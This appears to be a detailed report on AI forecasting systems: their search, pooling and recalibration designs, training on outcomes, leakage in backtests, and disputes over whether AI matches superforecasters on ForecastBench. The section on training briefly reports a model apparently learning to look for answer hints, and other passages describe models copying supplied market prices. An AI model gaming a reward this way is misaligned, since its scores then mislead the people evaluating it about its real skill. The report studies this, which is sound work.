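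A direct comparison of methods would be quicker. Organisers could ask some forecasters to start from historical base rates and others to extrapolate from scaling, and have both groups answer the same questions about AI and about slower-moving fields. If base rates are the problem, the second group should be more accurate on AI year after year and less accurate on the other fields. If the early misses were one piece of bad luck, neither method should have a lasting advantage on AI. The XPT found that assuming trends would continue gave more accurate forecasts than individual forecasters did, but this can't settle the question because the result covers all 38 questions together.

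The XPT's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so the outcome will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't.

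## Building an AI system that forecasts

In the AI systems that now rival good human forecasters, a language model does the reading and reasoning, while a program controls what it reads, how many times it answers and how its answers are combined into one probability. Developers mostly compare designs by testing them on past questions, which can make a system look much better than it is.

### One question, step by step

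In early 2026, Metaculus asked the bots in one of its tournaments whether OpenAI would file a registration statement for a stock market listing before 15 March. A language model's training data ends months before most people use it, so a forecast based only on that data would miss the latest news about OpenAI's plans.

A typical program would first have the model split the question into smaller ones, such as whether OpenAI has hired banks, what its executives have said about timing, and how long companies usually take to file after hiring banks. The model turns these into search queries, and a search service returns articles. The program then discards those that are irrelevant or out of date.

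Next, the model estimates a base rate, such as how often companies that were reportedly preparing a listing filed within ten weeks. Suppose the estimate is 15%. The model then adjusts it based on the information about OpenAI in the articles. Before its own bots give a probability, Metaculus prompts them to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, and one scenario for each answer. It also instructs them to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

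Suppose the model's forecast is 8%. A second run might find different articles and produce a forecast of 12%, so the program repeats the process several times, sometimes with different models, and pools the forecasts. Some programs then recalibrate the result, because many language models give probabilities too close to 50%. A simple formula can correct this by moving the forecast closer to 0% or 100%. The formula in the AIA Forecaster, a system described below, would turn a pooled forecast of 10% into about 2%.

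Halawi and colleagues built an early AI forecasting system in 2024. Its model wrote its search queries before reading anything, so it couldn't base a new search on what it had read. The system combined several forecasts with a trimmed mean, an average that limits the influence of outliers. Some later developers changed both the search method and the way forecasts were combined.

### The AIA Forecaster

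*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. It runs ten independent copies of a language model, usually OpenAI's o3. Each copy chooses its own searches and uses the results to decide what to look up next. Another copy, the supervisor, compares the ten explanations, finds disagreements (such as different base rates) and runs more searches to resolve them. It then proposes a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change. If that confidence is high, the system uses the new forecast. Otherwise, it uses the average of the ten original forecasts.

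The last step is Platt scaling, which here extremises the forecasts, meaning it moves them away from 50%. It raises the odds to a power of about 1.73, so a forecast of 70% becomes 81%. Alur and colleagues took the power from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it to their test questions. Fitting it to those questions would have overstated the system's accuracy.

The table shows Brier scores for different versions on 498 questions from ForecastBench.

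| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Search queries written in advance | 0.1174 |
| Model directs its own search, one forecast | 0.1182 |
| Model directs its own search, average of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| The same, with a supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Full system | 0.1076 |

The full system's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Search and recalibration brought the largest improvements. The supervisor may add little once the program has recalibrated the forecasts, because recalibrating the plain average of ten forecasts gave a score of 0.1076, the same as the full system's.

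Other ways of letting a model combine the forecasts did worse than averaging. Having a model read all ten and write a final forecast, which Halawi and colleagues had also tried, scored 0.1168. Asking a model to pick the best of the ten scored 0.1191. Alur and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to outliers. The computer scientist Kevin Murphy tried a supervisor like the AIA Forecaster's in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) and found it less accurate than a plain average, though he gives no figures.

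In Murphy's own system, the model keeps a short summary of a probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions, and updates it after every search. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, this raised accuracy from about 70 to 73 on an index where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It also helped a smaller Google model but not OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the benefit of a design may depend on the model.

Some earlier studies had found that search didn't improve forecasts. Alur and colleagues attribute this to poor searches and to researchers often giving the model the current prediction market price, which already reflects most of the news. On 76 ForecastBench questions drawn from prediction markets, a model with neither search nor the price scored 0.116. This improved to 0.103 with only the price, 0.085 with only search, and 0.075 with both. The market price itself scored 0.096, so the model with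 only the price would have done better by copying it.

Search helped even more on 64 markets that were still open when the system made its forecasts. The system scored 0.100 with search. Without search, it scored 0.361, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

Alur and colleagues also tested the system on harder questions from 322 heavily traded markets, mostly about politics, the economy and technology. They asked about each market at five dates, which gave 1,610 questions. The market price was more accurate, scoring 0.111 to the AIA Forecaster's 0.126. They then calculated which weighted average of the two would have scored best, and found it was 67% market price and 33% AIA Forecaster. If the market said 40% and the AIA Forecaster 70%, for example, this average would be 50%. It scored 0.106, better than either alone, so the AIA Forecaster's predictions contained information that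 the market price lacked.

The five questions about each market share one outcome, so the sample is less informative than 1,610 separate questions would be. On the 76 easier market questions, mixing in the market price didn't help the AIA Forecaster, which scored 0.075 alone and 0.079 with the price.

### Cassi's pipeline and a simpler rival

The company Cassi AI had the leading system on ForecastBench in July 2026. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes how the system worked in January. It generated sub-questions and search queries, retrieved current articles, and filtered them for relevance and recency. Several models (o3 and GPT-5) then made forecasts, and another model analysed their reasoning and produced the final forecast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the July version had a similar structure but gathered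 and organised information better.

On questions from prediction platforms, Cassi's program also compares its forecast with the market price. If they differ a lot, a model reviews the forecast and can change it. This improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01, which is large compared with the 0.017 gap to the superforecasters. But a score that relies on the price is weaker evidence of the system's own judgment. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that by August 2026, no system on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the price it was given.

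In January, Cassi was tied with a much simpler system from xAI. xAI gave a preview version of its Grok 4.20 model the question and standard tools for searching and running code, then averaged eight of its forecasts. The tie shows that a good model can compete without Cassi's extra steps, though those steps may still have helped Cassi, since the two companies used different models.

Cassi doesn't recalibrate its forecasts, because it finds that current models are already well calibrated. Recalibrating with Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of Metaculus's bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions in the first half of 2025, according to Metaculus, but Murphy found no clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models may be less prone to hedging. If a model's 70% forecasts already come true 70% of the time, moving them to 81% worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.013, so developers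 should check calibration before applying a correction.

### Training a model on outcomes

All of these programs use an existing model without training it further. Developers can also train the model on questions whose answers they know. Halawi and colleagues collected a model's written reasoning on past questions, kept the examples whose forecasts were more accurate than the crowd's, and trained a model to imitate them.

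More recent work mostly uses reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, a formula gives each answer a reward based on the actual outcome, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. Nobody has to write examples of good reasoning. Researchers also don't have to wait for future events, because they can use past events that happened after the model's original training data ends.

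This takes far more questions than people have written for forecasting platforms. Most platform questions also have yes-or-no answers, so bad reasoning often reaches the right answer by luck and is rewarded. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead generated questions from the news, with short answers such as a name or a place. One question asked who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025.

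Chandak and colleagues started with about 248,000 articles from five news outlets. One language model wrote up to three questions per article, almost 745,000 in total. A second model rejected 60% of them, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer, and then chose the best remaining question from each article. It also rewrote questions that gave away the answer. After removing questions with numerical answers and questions about older events, they had about 52,000. When they didn't remove the giveaways, training made the forecasting model worse, possibly because it learned to look for hints.

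For each question, the model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. One part of the reward is a version of the Brier score, 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q²

As with the ordinary Brier score, the model does best by reporting an honest probability (q equal to p). Its expected reward is then p², so it also does best by choosing the most likely answer.

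However, p² is tiny for hard questions. An answer with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.0025, barely more than the zero the model gets if it gives no probability to any answer, so the reward does little to encourage exploration. Chandak and colleagues therefore added a reward for accuracy. If a right answer adds one point, the expected reward at 5% rises to 0.0525. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so the expected reward is still highest when q equals p. Rewarding accuracy alone made calibration worse, because the stated probability then had no effect on the reward.

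Chandak and colleagues report that training improved their model's accuracy, calibration and consistency. The model has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), but it performed about as well as much larger commercial models on questions from May to August 2025.

Metaculus reports results for two similar projects. The forecasting company Mantic trained the open model gpt-oss-120b, raising its score on past Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8 (higher is better). That made it about as accurate as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Another trained model, Foresight-32B, had a Brier score of 0.179 (lower is better), compared with 0.211 for a model about seven times its size without such training. Training can evidently make a small, cheap model competitive. It is unknown whether training would improve the best commercial models as much, because outside researchers would need the companies'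 cooperation to find out.

### What Metaculus's tournaments reveal about design

Metaculus's bot tournaments avoid the problems of testing on past questions because the bots forecast events that haven't happened yet. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. Metaculus ran 65 of the bots itself, using the same prompt with different models or search tools, so some of the comparisons are close to controlled experiments.

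Eight pairs of these bots differed only in how much reasoning the model did before answering, and the bot that reasoned more scored higher in all eight. With GPT-5.1, it averaged 11.3 and the other bot 4.6, where zero is the average of all the bots in the comparison. On a yes-or-no question, that gap is like giving the actual outcome a probability of 64% instead of 60%. Eight wins out of eight would have a probability of 1 in 256 if extra reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent tests, but they all answered the same questions, so they are not independent.

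Metaculus also gave one model, DeepSeek-R1, eleven search setups, including no search. The two best, Perplexity's Sonar Pro and AskNews, averaged 3.5 and 3.2, with wide margins of error. AskNews was clearly ahead of only three other setups. Metaculus concludes that no provider stands out, which matches its results from earlier seasons. This is consistent with the AIA Forecaster's results, which concern letting a model direct its own search rather than which company supplies the results.

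The value of an elaborate program is harder to measure. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus's best single-prompt bot came second out of 96, and Metaculus concluded that the underlying model mattered more than the program around it. Its best single-prompt bot came 14th out of 134 that autumn and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. By autumn 2025 most developers were using the latest models, and Metaculus argues that the program's design then made a much larger difference.

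The falling rank is only a correlation, and it may exaggerate the change because 14th out of 134 and 18th out of 173 are almost the same as a share of the field. The best single-prompt bot in spring used GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten highest-placed developers who answered a survey had used the newer GPT-5.4, so some of their lead probably came from the model.

A comparison from autumn 2025 partly addresses this problem. The five best elaborate bots beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question, which Metaculus equates to about nine months of progress in the underlying models. But the top five of more than a hundred bots will include some lucky ones, so their lead overstates how much a typical elaborate bot improves on a simple one.

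Metaculus's surveys of developers provide only correlations, and many of them haven't lasted. In autumn 2025, prize winners who capped extreme forecasts tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.48), as did those who calculated base rates carefully (0.38). Both correlations were close to zero in the spring 2026 survey, though they covered all respondents with enough forecasts, not just winners. Using GPT-5.4 had the strongest correlation with success in the spring survey, at 0.42, but none of the 33 features was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

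Respondents also weren't typical, because prize winners had to answer the survey. Of those in the analysis, 62% had won a prize, compared with 28% of all developers. Bots that pooled several forecasts did slightly worse than others, although pooling helped in Alur and colleagues' direct test. Developers would learn more about whether a feature works by running the same bot with and without it.

### How tests on past questions mislead

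Live tournaments are slow, so most developers backtest, which means asking the system about past events while withholding later information. A backtest can cover thousands of questions in a day, but it measures forecasting only if nothing reveals the outcomes. Outcomes can leak through the model's training data, the search results or the choice of questions.

A model tested on past events may reproduce the outcomes from its training data instead of forecasting them. Halawi and colleagues avoided this by testing only on questions published after their models' training data ended. But published cutoff dates aren't always reliable, and some companies don't give one. When Chandak and colleagues asked their starting model, Qwen3, for its cutoff, it gave inconsistent dates. They therefore tested it only on events after its release in April 2025, which couldn't be in its training data.

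A tester can detect memorized outcomes by running the model without search on events from before and after its supposed cutoff. If accuracy drops sharply at that date, the earlier answers probably came from memory. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. Metaculus cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know the outcome.

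Search results are harder to control. Alur and colleagues asked a search service for information about the fashion company Tapestry as of 21 July 2024, and the answer included its share price a year later because the service had read a page with a live price display. Web pages such as Wikipedia articles also change after publication, and search engines usually return the latest version. Paleka and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that even the ranking of search results can leak information, as Chandak and colleagues note. An old article about an obscure politician may rank highly today only because that politician later won.

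To find such leaks, Alur and colleagues had a language model check the search results for information from after the cutoff, then checked 502 of its decisions by hand. The model had caught 16 of the 25 real leaks and wrongly flagged 65 clean results. They estimate that about 1.65% of all search results leaked something. At that rate, if a forecast draws on 50 results and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 56%. Removing every flagged result barely changed the system's Brier score, from 0.1159 to 0.1161. This is reassuring, although the leaks that the model missed were still there.

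In the same study, leaks made another model, gpt-oss-120b, appear to beat both the AIA Forecaster and the market, with a score of 0.108 on the 1,610 harder market questions. Alur and colleagues called its performance a mirage after finding that 17% of its news queries had returned information from the future, which affected 57% of the questions.

Murphy's system combines four defences: it filters searches by date, uses a model to remove suspicious results, cuts off data series at the forecast date and blocks the websites that settle the questions. A second model still flagged 1.5% of the remaining results.

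A frozen archive is safer. Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of news sites and let their model read only articles from at least a month before a question resolved. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) used about 18 million Reddit posts and comments, and a program checked the date of each one before the model saw it. Even without later posts, search still improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models tested. Search made forecasts worse where Reddit had offered only speculation.

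But hindsight affected that study's choice of questions. Ye and colleagues wanted events that Reddit had discussed in advance, so they scored each market by how strongly earlier posts supported the side that turned out to be right, and kept only markets with strong support. This favours questions on which searching Reddit leads to the correct answer, so search probably helps less on ordinary questions.

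They also balanced the answers, keeping 106 markets that resolved yes and 110 that resolved no, although 83% of the original markets had resolved no. A forecaster who knew only this base rate and always answered 17% would get a respectable Brier score of 0.14 on the original markets but 0.35 on the balanced set, which is worse than always answering 50%.

A test can be biased even if it includes every resolved question. Suppose a tester in 2026 collects resolved questions of the form "Will this happen by 2030?" Only those where the event has happened have resolved so far, so a system that always answers yes would get a perfect score. To detect this bias, a tester can list every question that was open on a given date and check how many are missing from the test and how the rest resolved.

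Testing a system on questions that are still open rules out all three kinds of leak, provided that nobody drops questions afterwards, but the tester has to wait for the questions to resolve. Alur and colleagues' live test had only 64 resolved markets after eleven days. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.100 on these and the market scored 0.111, but the sample was too small to tell which was better.

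## Comparing AI with superforecasters on ForecastBench

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its benchmark of questions about future events. Parity here means the institute found no statistically significant difference between the two, not that it had shown them to be equal. The superforecasters had made their forecasts in July 2024, on questions that none of the new systems answered. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had apparently not published results by early December, so the comparison still depends on the 2024 forecasts.

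### Questions from databases and questions from markets

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 yes-or-no questions, half of them dataset questions and half market questions. The institute's software writes the dataset questions by filling in templates with figures from public sources, such as ACLED (a database of conflicts and protests), Wikipedia and Yahoo! Finance. Bastani and colleagues give the example of a September 2025 question on whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual in the 30 days before 27 December. The software takes the market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

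The software adds new questions every night, checks which old ones have resolved and updates the scores. Every two weeks it draws a new round of questions. It fixes them ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people, but AI teams receive them only 24 hours before the deadline. A market question needs one forecast, while a dataset question can need up to eight because it asks about the same quantity at several dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

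Each market question comes with the market's price on the day the software finalized the questions. On the main ranking, the tournament leaderboard, AI systems may use that price, search the web and combine several models. A separate baseline leaderboard ranks models that receive neither prices nor tools.

A new system appears on the tournament leaderboard only after 50 days, because the institute found earlier rankings unreliable. A preliminary leaderboard ranks it on dataset questions alone, usually after about ten days.

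### The superforecasters' only round

The human scores come from an experiment by Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), described in *ForecastBench*. They recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days and gave each of them 20 random questions from a set of 200. About halfway through, the superforecasters could see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss them, and answer additional questions. Each question received at least three forecasts and about eight on average. The superforecasters' score is the score of their median forecast. Karger and colleagues also surveyed 500 members of the public.

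The table shows the Brier scores on this set, where lower is better. The overall score gives the two types of question equal weight.

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public, median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without prices | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

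All forecasters in the table answered the same questions, and the superforecasters' lead over the best AI was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

The first version of the benchmark also had 500 combination questions, which asked for the probability that two events would both happen, or that one would happen without the other. On a set that included some of these, the superforecasters scored 0.076 and the best AI scored 0.130, even though the researchers calculated the superforecasters' combination answers as if the two events were independent, which put them at a disadvantage. Rounds now have only the 500 single questions, so they no longer include the combination questions that AI did badly on in 2024.

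### How to compare forecasters who answered different questions

The questions from 2024 and 2026 may differ in difficulty, so the institute subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score on it. For a market question, this estimate is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the market gave 70% to an event that happened, the estimate is 0.09. A forecaster who gave it 80% has a Brier score of 0.04 and an adjusted score of −0.05. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster did better than the market.

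Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute uses a two-way fixed effects model. It treats each Brier score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and another for the question, and finds the numbers that best fit all the scores. AI models that took part in several rounds make it possible to compare forecasters who never answered the same questions.

For example, suppose the superforecasters averaged 0.10 on the 2024 questions and an older AI model averaged 0.15. On the 2026 questions, the older model averages 0.20 and a new system averages 0.14. The older model is 0.05 worse than the superforecasters and 0.06 worse than the new system, so the new system counts as 0.01 better than the superforecasters.

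This calculation assumes that the older model forecasts as well in 2026 as it did in 2024, but its knowledge is now out of date. If that adds 0.02 to its score on the 2026 questions, the questions are easier than the calculation suggests, and the new system is actually 0.01 behind. To limit this problem, the institute stops using a model to estimate difficulty more than a year after its training data ends, according to the pseudonymous forum writer Dominus. Comparing 2024 with 2026 therefore requires a chain of several models, and each link adds some error. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that even GPT-4.5, released seven months after the human round, answered none of the questions the superforecasters did.

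The market adjustment depends on a different assumption, that beating the market by a given amount is equally difficult in both periods. This assumption could be wrong if, for instance, the markets became more accurate after 2024.

Finally, the institute adds a constant back to each adjusted score so that the results look like ordinary Brier scores. For market questions, the constant is the average difficulty of all questions in the pool.

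### The Brier Index

In March 2026, the institute began to publish these scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

The square root converts squared probabilities back into ordinary ones. The superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.086 at the time. Its square root is 0.293, which gives an index of 70.7. The institute published 70.6, presumably because it started from the unrounded score. The two best AI systems had a score of 0.103 and an index of 67.9. According to Kučinskas and colleagues, that gap equalled a little over a year of AI progress.

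Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. Someone would get an index of 70.6 by giving 70.6% to every event that happens and 29.4% to every event that doesn't. The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster gets right. A forecaster who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time, but has an index of only 51.

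Kučinskas and colleagues wrote that the index, like the Brier score, was strictly proper and so rewarded honest forecasts. A reader pointed out that this is wrong, and the Forecasting Research Institute agreed. On a single question, someone who thinks an event is 80% likely can expect an index of 68 if they report 80%, but 80 if they exaggerate to 100%. The leaderboard avoids most of this problem by averaging Brier scores over many questions before taking the square root. Always exaggerating would worsen a forecaster's average Brier score in the long run, and therefore lower their index.

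### The July 2026 claim

In July 2026, the institute could not reject the hypothesis that four AI entries on the tournament leaderboard were as accurate as the superforecasters. The leading entry, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. Four months earlier, the institute had projected from its trend line that AI would match the superforecasters in May 2027.

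Cassi's entry also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which the Forecasting Research Institute called a first for any AI system. An anonymous entry ranked above the median too. AI had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July, 17 entries ranked above them on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill in some ways, because they often require judgment about unusual events. Dataset questions mostly reward looking up figures and calculating base rates, which suits language models.

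The institute's post notes that its extrapolation from the superforecasters' 2024 predictions becomes less reliable over time, and that the scores may shift as more questions resolve. It also notes that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, so the results are more consistent with parity than with a win for AI. Other descriptions have been less careful, such as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), which cites ForecastBench as an example of AI forecasters that "equal or beat" the best humans.

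### Why a high p-value does not prove equality

Cassi's p-value of 0.41 means that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the direction the institute tested, 41% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 41% chance that the two are equally accurate, or that any difference must be small. The test may have found no significant difference because there isn't one or because it had too little data, and we can't tell which from the p-value alone.

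Dominus found that only 57 of the market questions the superforecasters answered had resolved by August 2026. On these, their median forecast beat the market by 0.017 Brier points (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.035). Cassi beat the market by 0.022 points on its own set of questions (0.006 to 0.040).

If the two errors are independent and roughly symmetrical, the interval around Cassi's 0.005 lead over the superforecasters runs from a lead of about 0.029 for Cassi to a lead of about 0.020 for the superforecasters. In early 2026, the superforecasters led the best AI by 0.017 overall. If their true lead on market questions were still that large, a test on these data at the usual 5% level would detect it only about 40% of the time.

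The institute's p-values are for the overall score, which also includes dataset questions. But that score gives the superforecasters' 57 market results the same total weight as their 521 dataset results, many of which are the same question at different dates. Each market result therefore counts about nine times as much as a dataset result, so a few surprising outcomes could noticeably change the comparison.

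To show that two forecasters are about equally accurate, the organisers would have to say in advance how small a difference must be not to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit. If they set the limit at 0.01 Brier points, the market data would not be enough, because the interval includes differences of 0.02 or more in either direction. Even if the two forecasters were exactly equal, both would need to answer more than four times as many questions to meet that limit.

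### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment published *Not So Fast* about a week after the institute's announcement. Although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, several of its objections are reasonable, and the institute had already conceded some of them.

Its main objection is that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with a human baseline that hasn't been updated since 2024. Good Judgment's earlier article, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, adds that AI developers now know the templates and sources of the dataset questions and can train for them, whereas the superforecasters had never seen the questions. The institute's response is to adjust for difficulty for now and run a new human round later. Good Judgment replies that another one-off round would only produce a newer baseline that would also go out of date. It wants a continuing competition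 in which people can update their forecasts on questions that decision-makers have nominated.

The old baseline makes the comparison less certain, but it could favour either side. Superforecasters might do better in 2026 than they did in 2024, partly because they can now use AI themselves, but the difficulty adjustment might also have made AI look worse than it is. Good Judgment pointed to Metaculus's competitions, which use fresh human forecasts, as evidence that people were still well ahead. By summer 2026, however, people's lead in those competitions had fallen to 0.26 points per question and was not statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

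Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although its research shows that teams do better. This is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues let them see and discuss one another's forecasts for about half of the experiment. But each question had an average of only eight forecasters, while Good Judgment says that even its basic projects use at least 16, update forecasts continuously and have reviewers challenge them. The 2024 round may therefore underestimate what a well-organised human team can do. A reader of Bastani and colleagues' results complained that the comparison was instead unfair to the AI, because it matched one model against the median of a whole crowd. That complaint is weaker now that the leading AI systems also pool several forecasts.

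Another objection concerns the choice of questions. The institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment notes that anyone could resolve these with a sports or climate database, while its clients ask about emerging risks that have little data. The institute plans to change the dataset questions and add questions that ask for a range of values instead of a yes or no. Neither change would necessarily add more questions like the ones Good Judgment's clients ask.

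### Copying and the number of entries

Good Judgment suspects that the leading AI systems mostly repeat market prices. The institute documented the problem in 2025, when GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. On 26 of 122 questions, the model's forecast was identical to the market price. Good Judgment complains that the July announcement didn't mention this.

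The institute's earlier publications provide two answers. The baseline leaderboard shows how models perform without the market price, although Dominus reports that the institute plans to retire that leaderboard. On the tournament leaderboard, the market score subtracts the market's own Brier score, so a system can't rank above the market just by copying its price. Copying the price could explain why a system comes close to the superforecasters, but not why Cassi outranked them.

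The superforecasters also had the market prices, and Dominus found that they used them in their written explanations. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

As outside evidence, Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did about as well as the market, and it wrote that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s. This evidence is thin because the Federal Reserve has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test can cover only about 14 decisions. The differences in score can also be small. If an event happens, a forecast of 100% beats a forecast of 92% by only 0.006 Brier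 points.

The number of AI entries is also a problem, because the best of many scores is probably a lucky one. If ten AI systems and the superforecasters were all equally accurate and their scores equally noisy, the superforecasters would come first only about one time in eleven. Good Judgment makes a related point in its April article. Four Google DeepMind entries were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March, but three had fallen below them by April, which Good Judgment calls "noise in a small sample".

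The 50-day wait is the institute's main protection against such temporary leads. It helps with scores based on few questions but doesn't remove the advantage of having many entries. Luck is an unlikely explanation for 17 entries ranking above the superforecasters on dataset questions by July. However, all 17 are compared with the same human score, so an error in estimating that score would affect every comparison.

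### Comparing everyone with the market price

Good Judgment wrote that nobody had explored whether the top systems forecast independently or just combine market prices. In August 2026, Dominus published an analysis that addresses part of this question. He used 423,396 resolved market forecasts to find what index a forecaster would get by submitting the market price unchanged.

A forecaster who submits the price from the due date has an adjusted score of exactly zero. In August the institute added back a constant of 0.0769, which gives that forecaster an index of (1 − √0.0769) × 100, or 72.3. But the price supplied with each question is ten days older. On 3,175 questions with both prices available, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. Adding the difference to the constant gives an index of 70.9 for a forecaster who repeats the supplied price.

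| Forecaster or rule | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi's entry | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters, median | 75.6 |
| Price on the due date, unchanged | 72.3 |
| Price supplied with the question, unchanged | 70.9 |
| Institute's own models, given the supplied price | 68.1 |
| Institute's own models, without the price | 51.5 |

Without the market price, the institute's own models typically did little better than if they had always answered 50%. Including the price added about 16 points, but the models would have done better still by returning it unchanged. Almost all of their accuracy came from the market, so the 68.1 alone could misleadingly suggest that they were nearly as good as superforecasters.

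Dominus then tested 527 entries, including the superforecasters, against the market. He resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times to see how much its average score might vary by luck. Of the entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after he corrected for the number of tests.

The correction matters because some entries will look better than the market by luck. Before correcting, Dominus found 437 entries that were clearly worse than the market, which left 90 that might be as good. If none of the 90 had a real advantage, about two would still look significantly better by chance. Cassi's entry (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were the only two that did.

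Dominus argues that readers can take these two results at face value because other people had singled out both forecasters before he ran the tests. The argument is strong for the superforecasters' result, since the institute chose them as its standard before they had made any forecasts. It is weaker for Cassi's, because the institute singled out Cassi's entry in July for leading the same leaderboard, presumably on many of the same results.

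The analysis agrees with the institute's published methods on the main points. Karger and colleagues confirm that the supplied price comes from the day the questions were fixed, and Bastani and colleagues confirm that the market's Brier score determines the difficulty of market questions. But Dominus's test doesn't fully support his summary that 442 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown, because it used the price on the due date, which is more accurate than the one the forecasters received. An entry could be slightly worse than the newer price and still better than the older one.

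Dominus also writes as if every forecaster had seen a price, but the institute runs many of its own models without giving them one. If the 527 entries include those runs, some of the 442 that did worse than the price were produced without it.

Dominus also gives an index of 70.9 for the price that forecasters actually received, which is a better benchmark. Of 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no higher than that, so about three-quarters were apparently no more accurate than the price, although this count makes no allowance for luck. Cassi and the superforecasters also did better against this price than Dominus's headline suggests, because it was older and about 0.008 Brier points worse than the one he compared them with.

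The price on the due date is still the fairer standard for a system that can search the web, because the system can look up the latest price before it answers. The institute told Dominus that it uses the due-date price for this reason.

### Why the superforecasters' index fell without new forecasts

The superforecasters' index on market questions was 80.3 in April 2026 and 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. Their adjusted score was −0.0173 throughout. Only the constant changed, because the pool of resolved questions became harder on average:

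- April: 0.0562 − 0.0173 = 0.0389, which gives an index of 80.3
- August: 0.0769 − 0.0173 = 0.0596, which gives an index of 75.6

The change in the constant also affects comparisons between forecasters. In April, Good Judgment calculated from the indexes that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With August's constant, the same forecasts would give a difference of about 33%. Comparing the adjusted scores, as Dominus recommends, is therefore a better way to follow progress over time.

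Cassi would have overtaken the superforecasters even if the index had not fallen, because the constant is the same for everyone. With April's constant, Cassi's index would have been about 81.5, still ahead of the superforecasters' 80.3. According to Dominus, an AI first passed them on 29 June. That is 50 days after 10 May, the date in the name of Cassi's entry, so Cassi probably took the lead on the first day it was eligible.

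## Comparing AI with human teams in live tournaments and markets

ForecastBench's superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so researchers need a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI systems. Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem because people and bots answer the same questions in the same week. The human team won clearly in three of the first four seasons. It also finished ahead in both 2026 seasons, but the margins were so small that those results could be due to chance.

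Other results look even better for AI and get more attention than the team contest, but they are weaker evidence about who forecasts better. AI entries took the first two places in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a public tournament, and some developers say they have made large profits by betting with AI on prediction markets.

### How Metaculus matches bots against Pros

Metaculus started the series in the third quarter of 2024 and now runs it as part of its AI forecasting benchmark, which it named FutureEval in February 2026. Developers enter bots to compete for $175,000 in prizes a year. Each season the bots answer several hundred questions, and ten Pro Forecasters answer a random subset of them.

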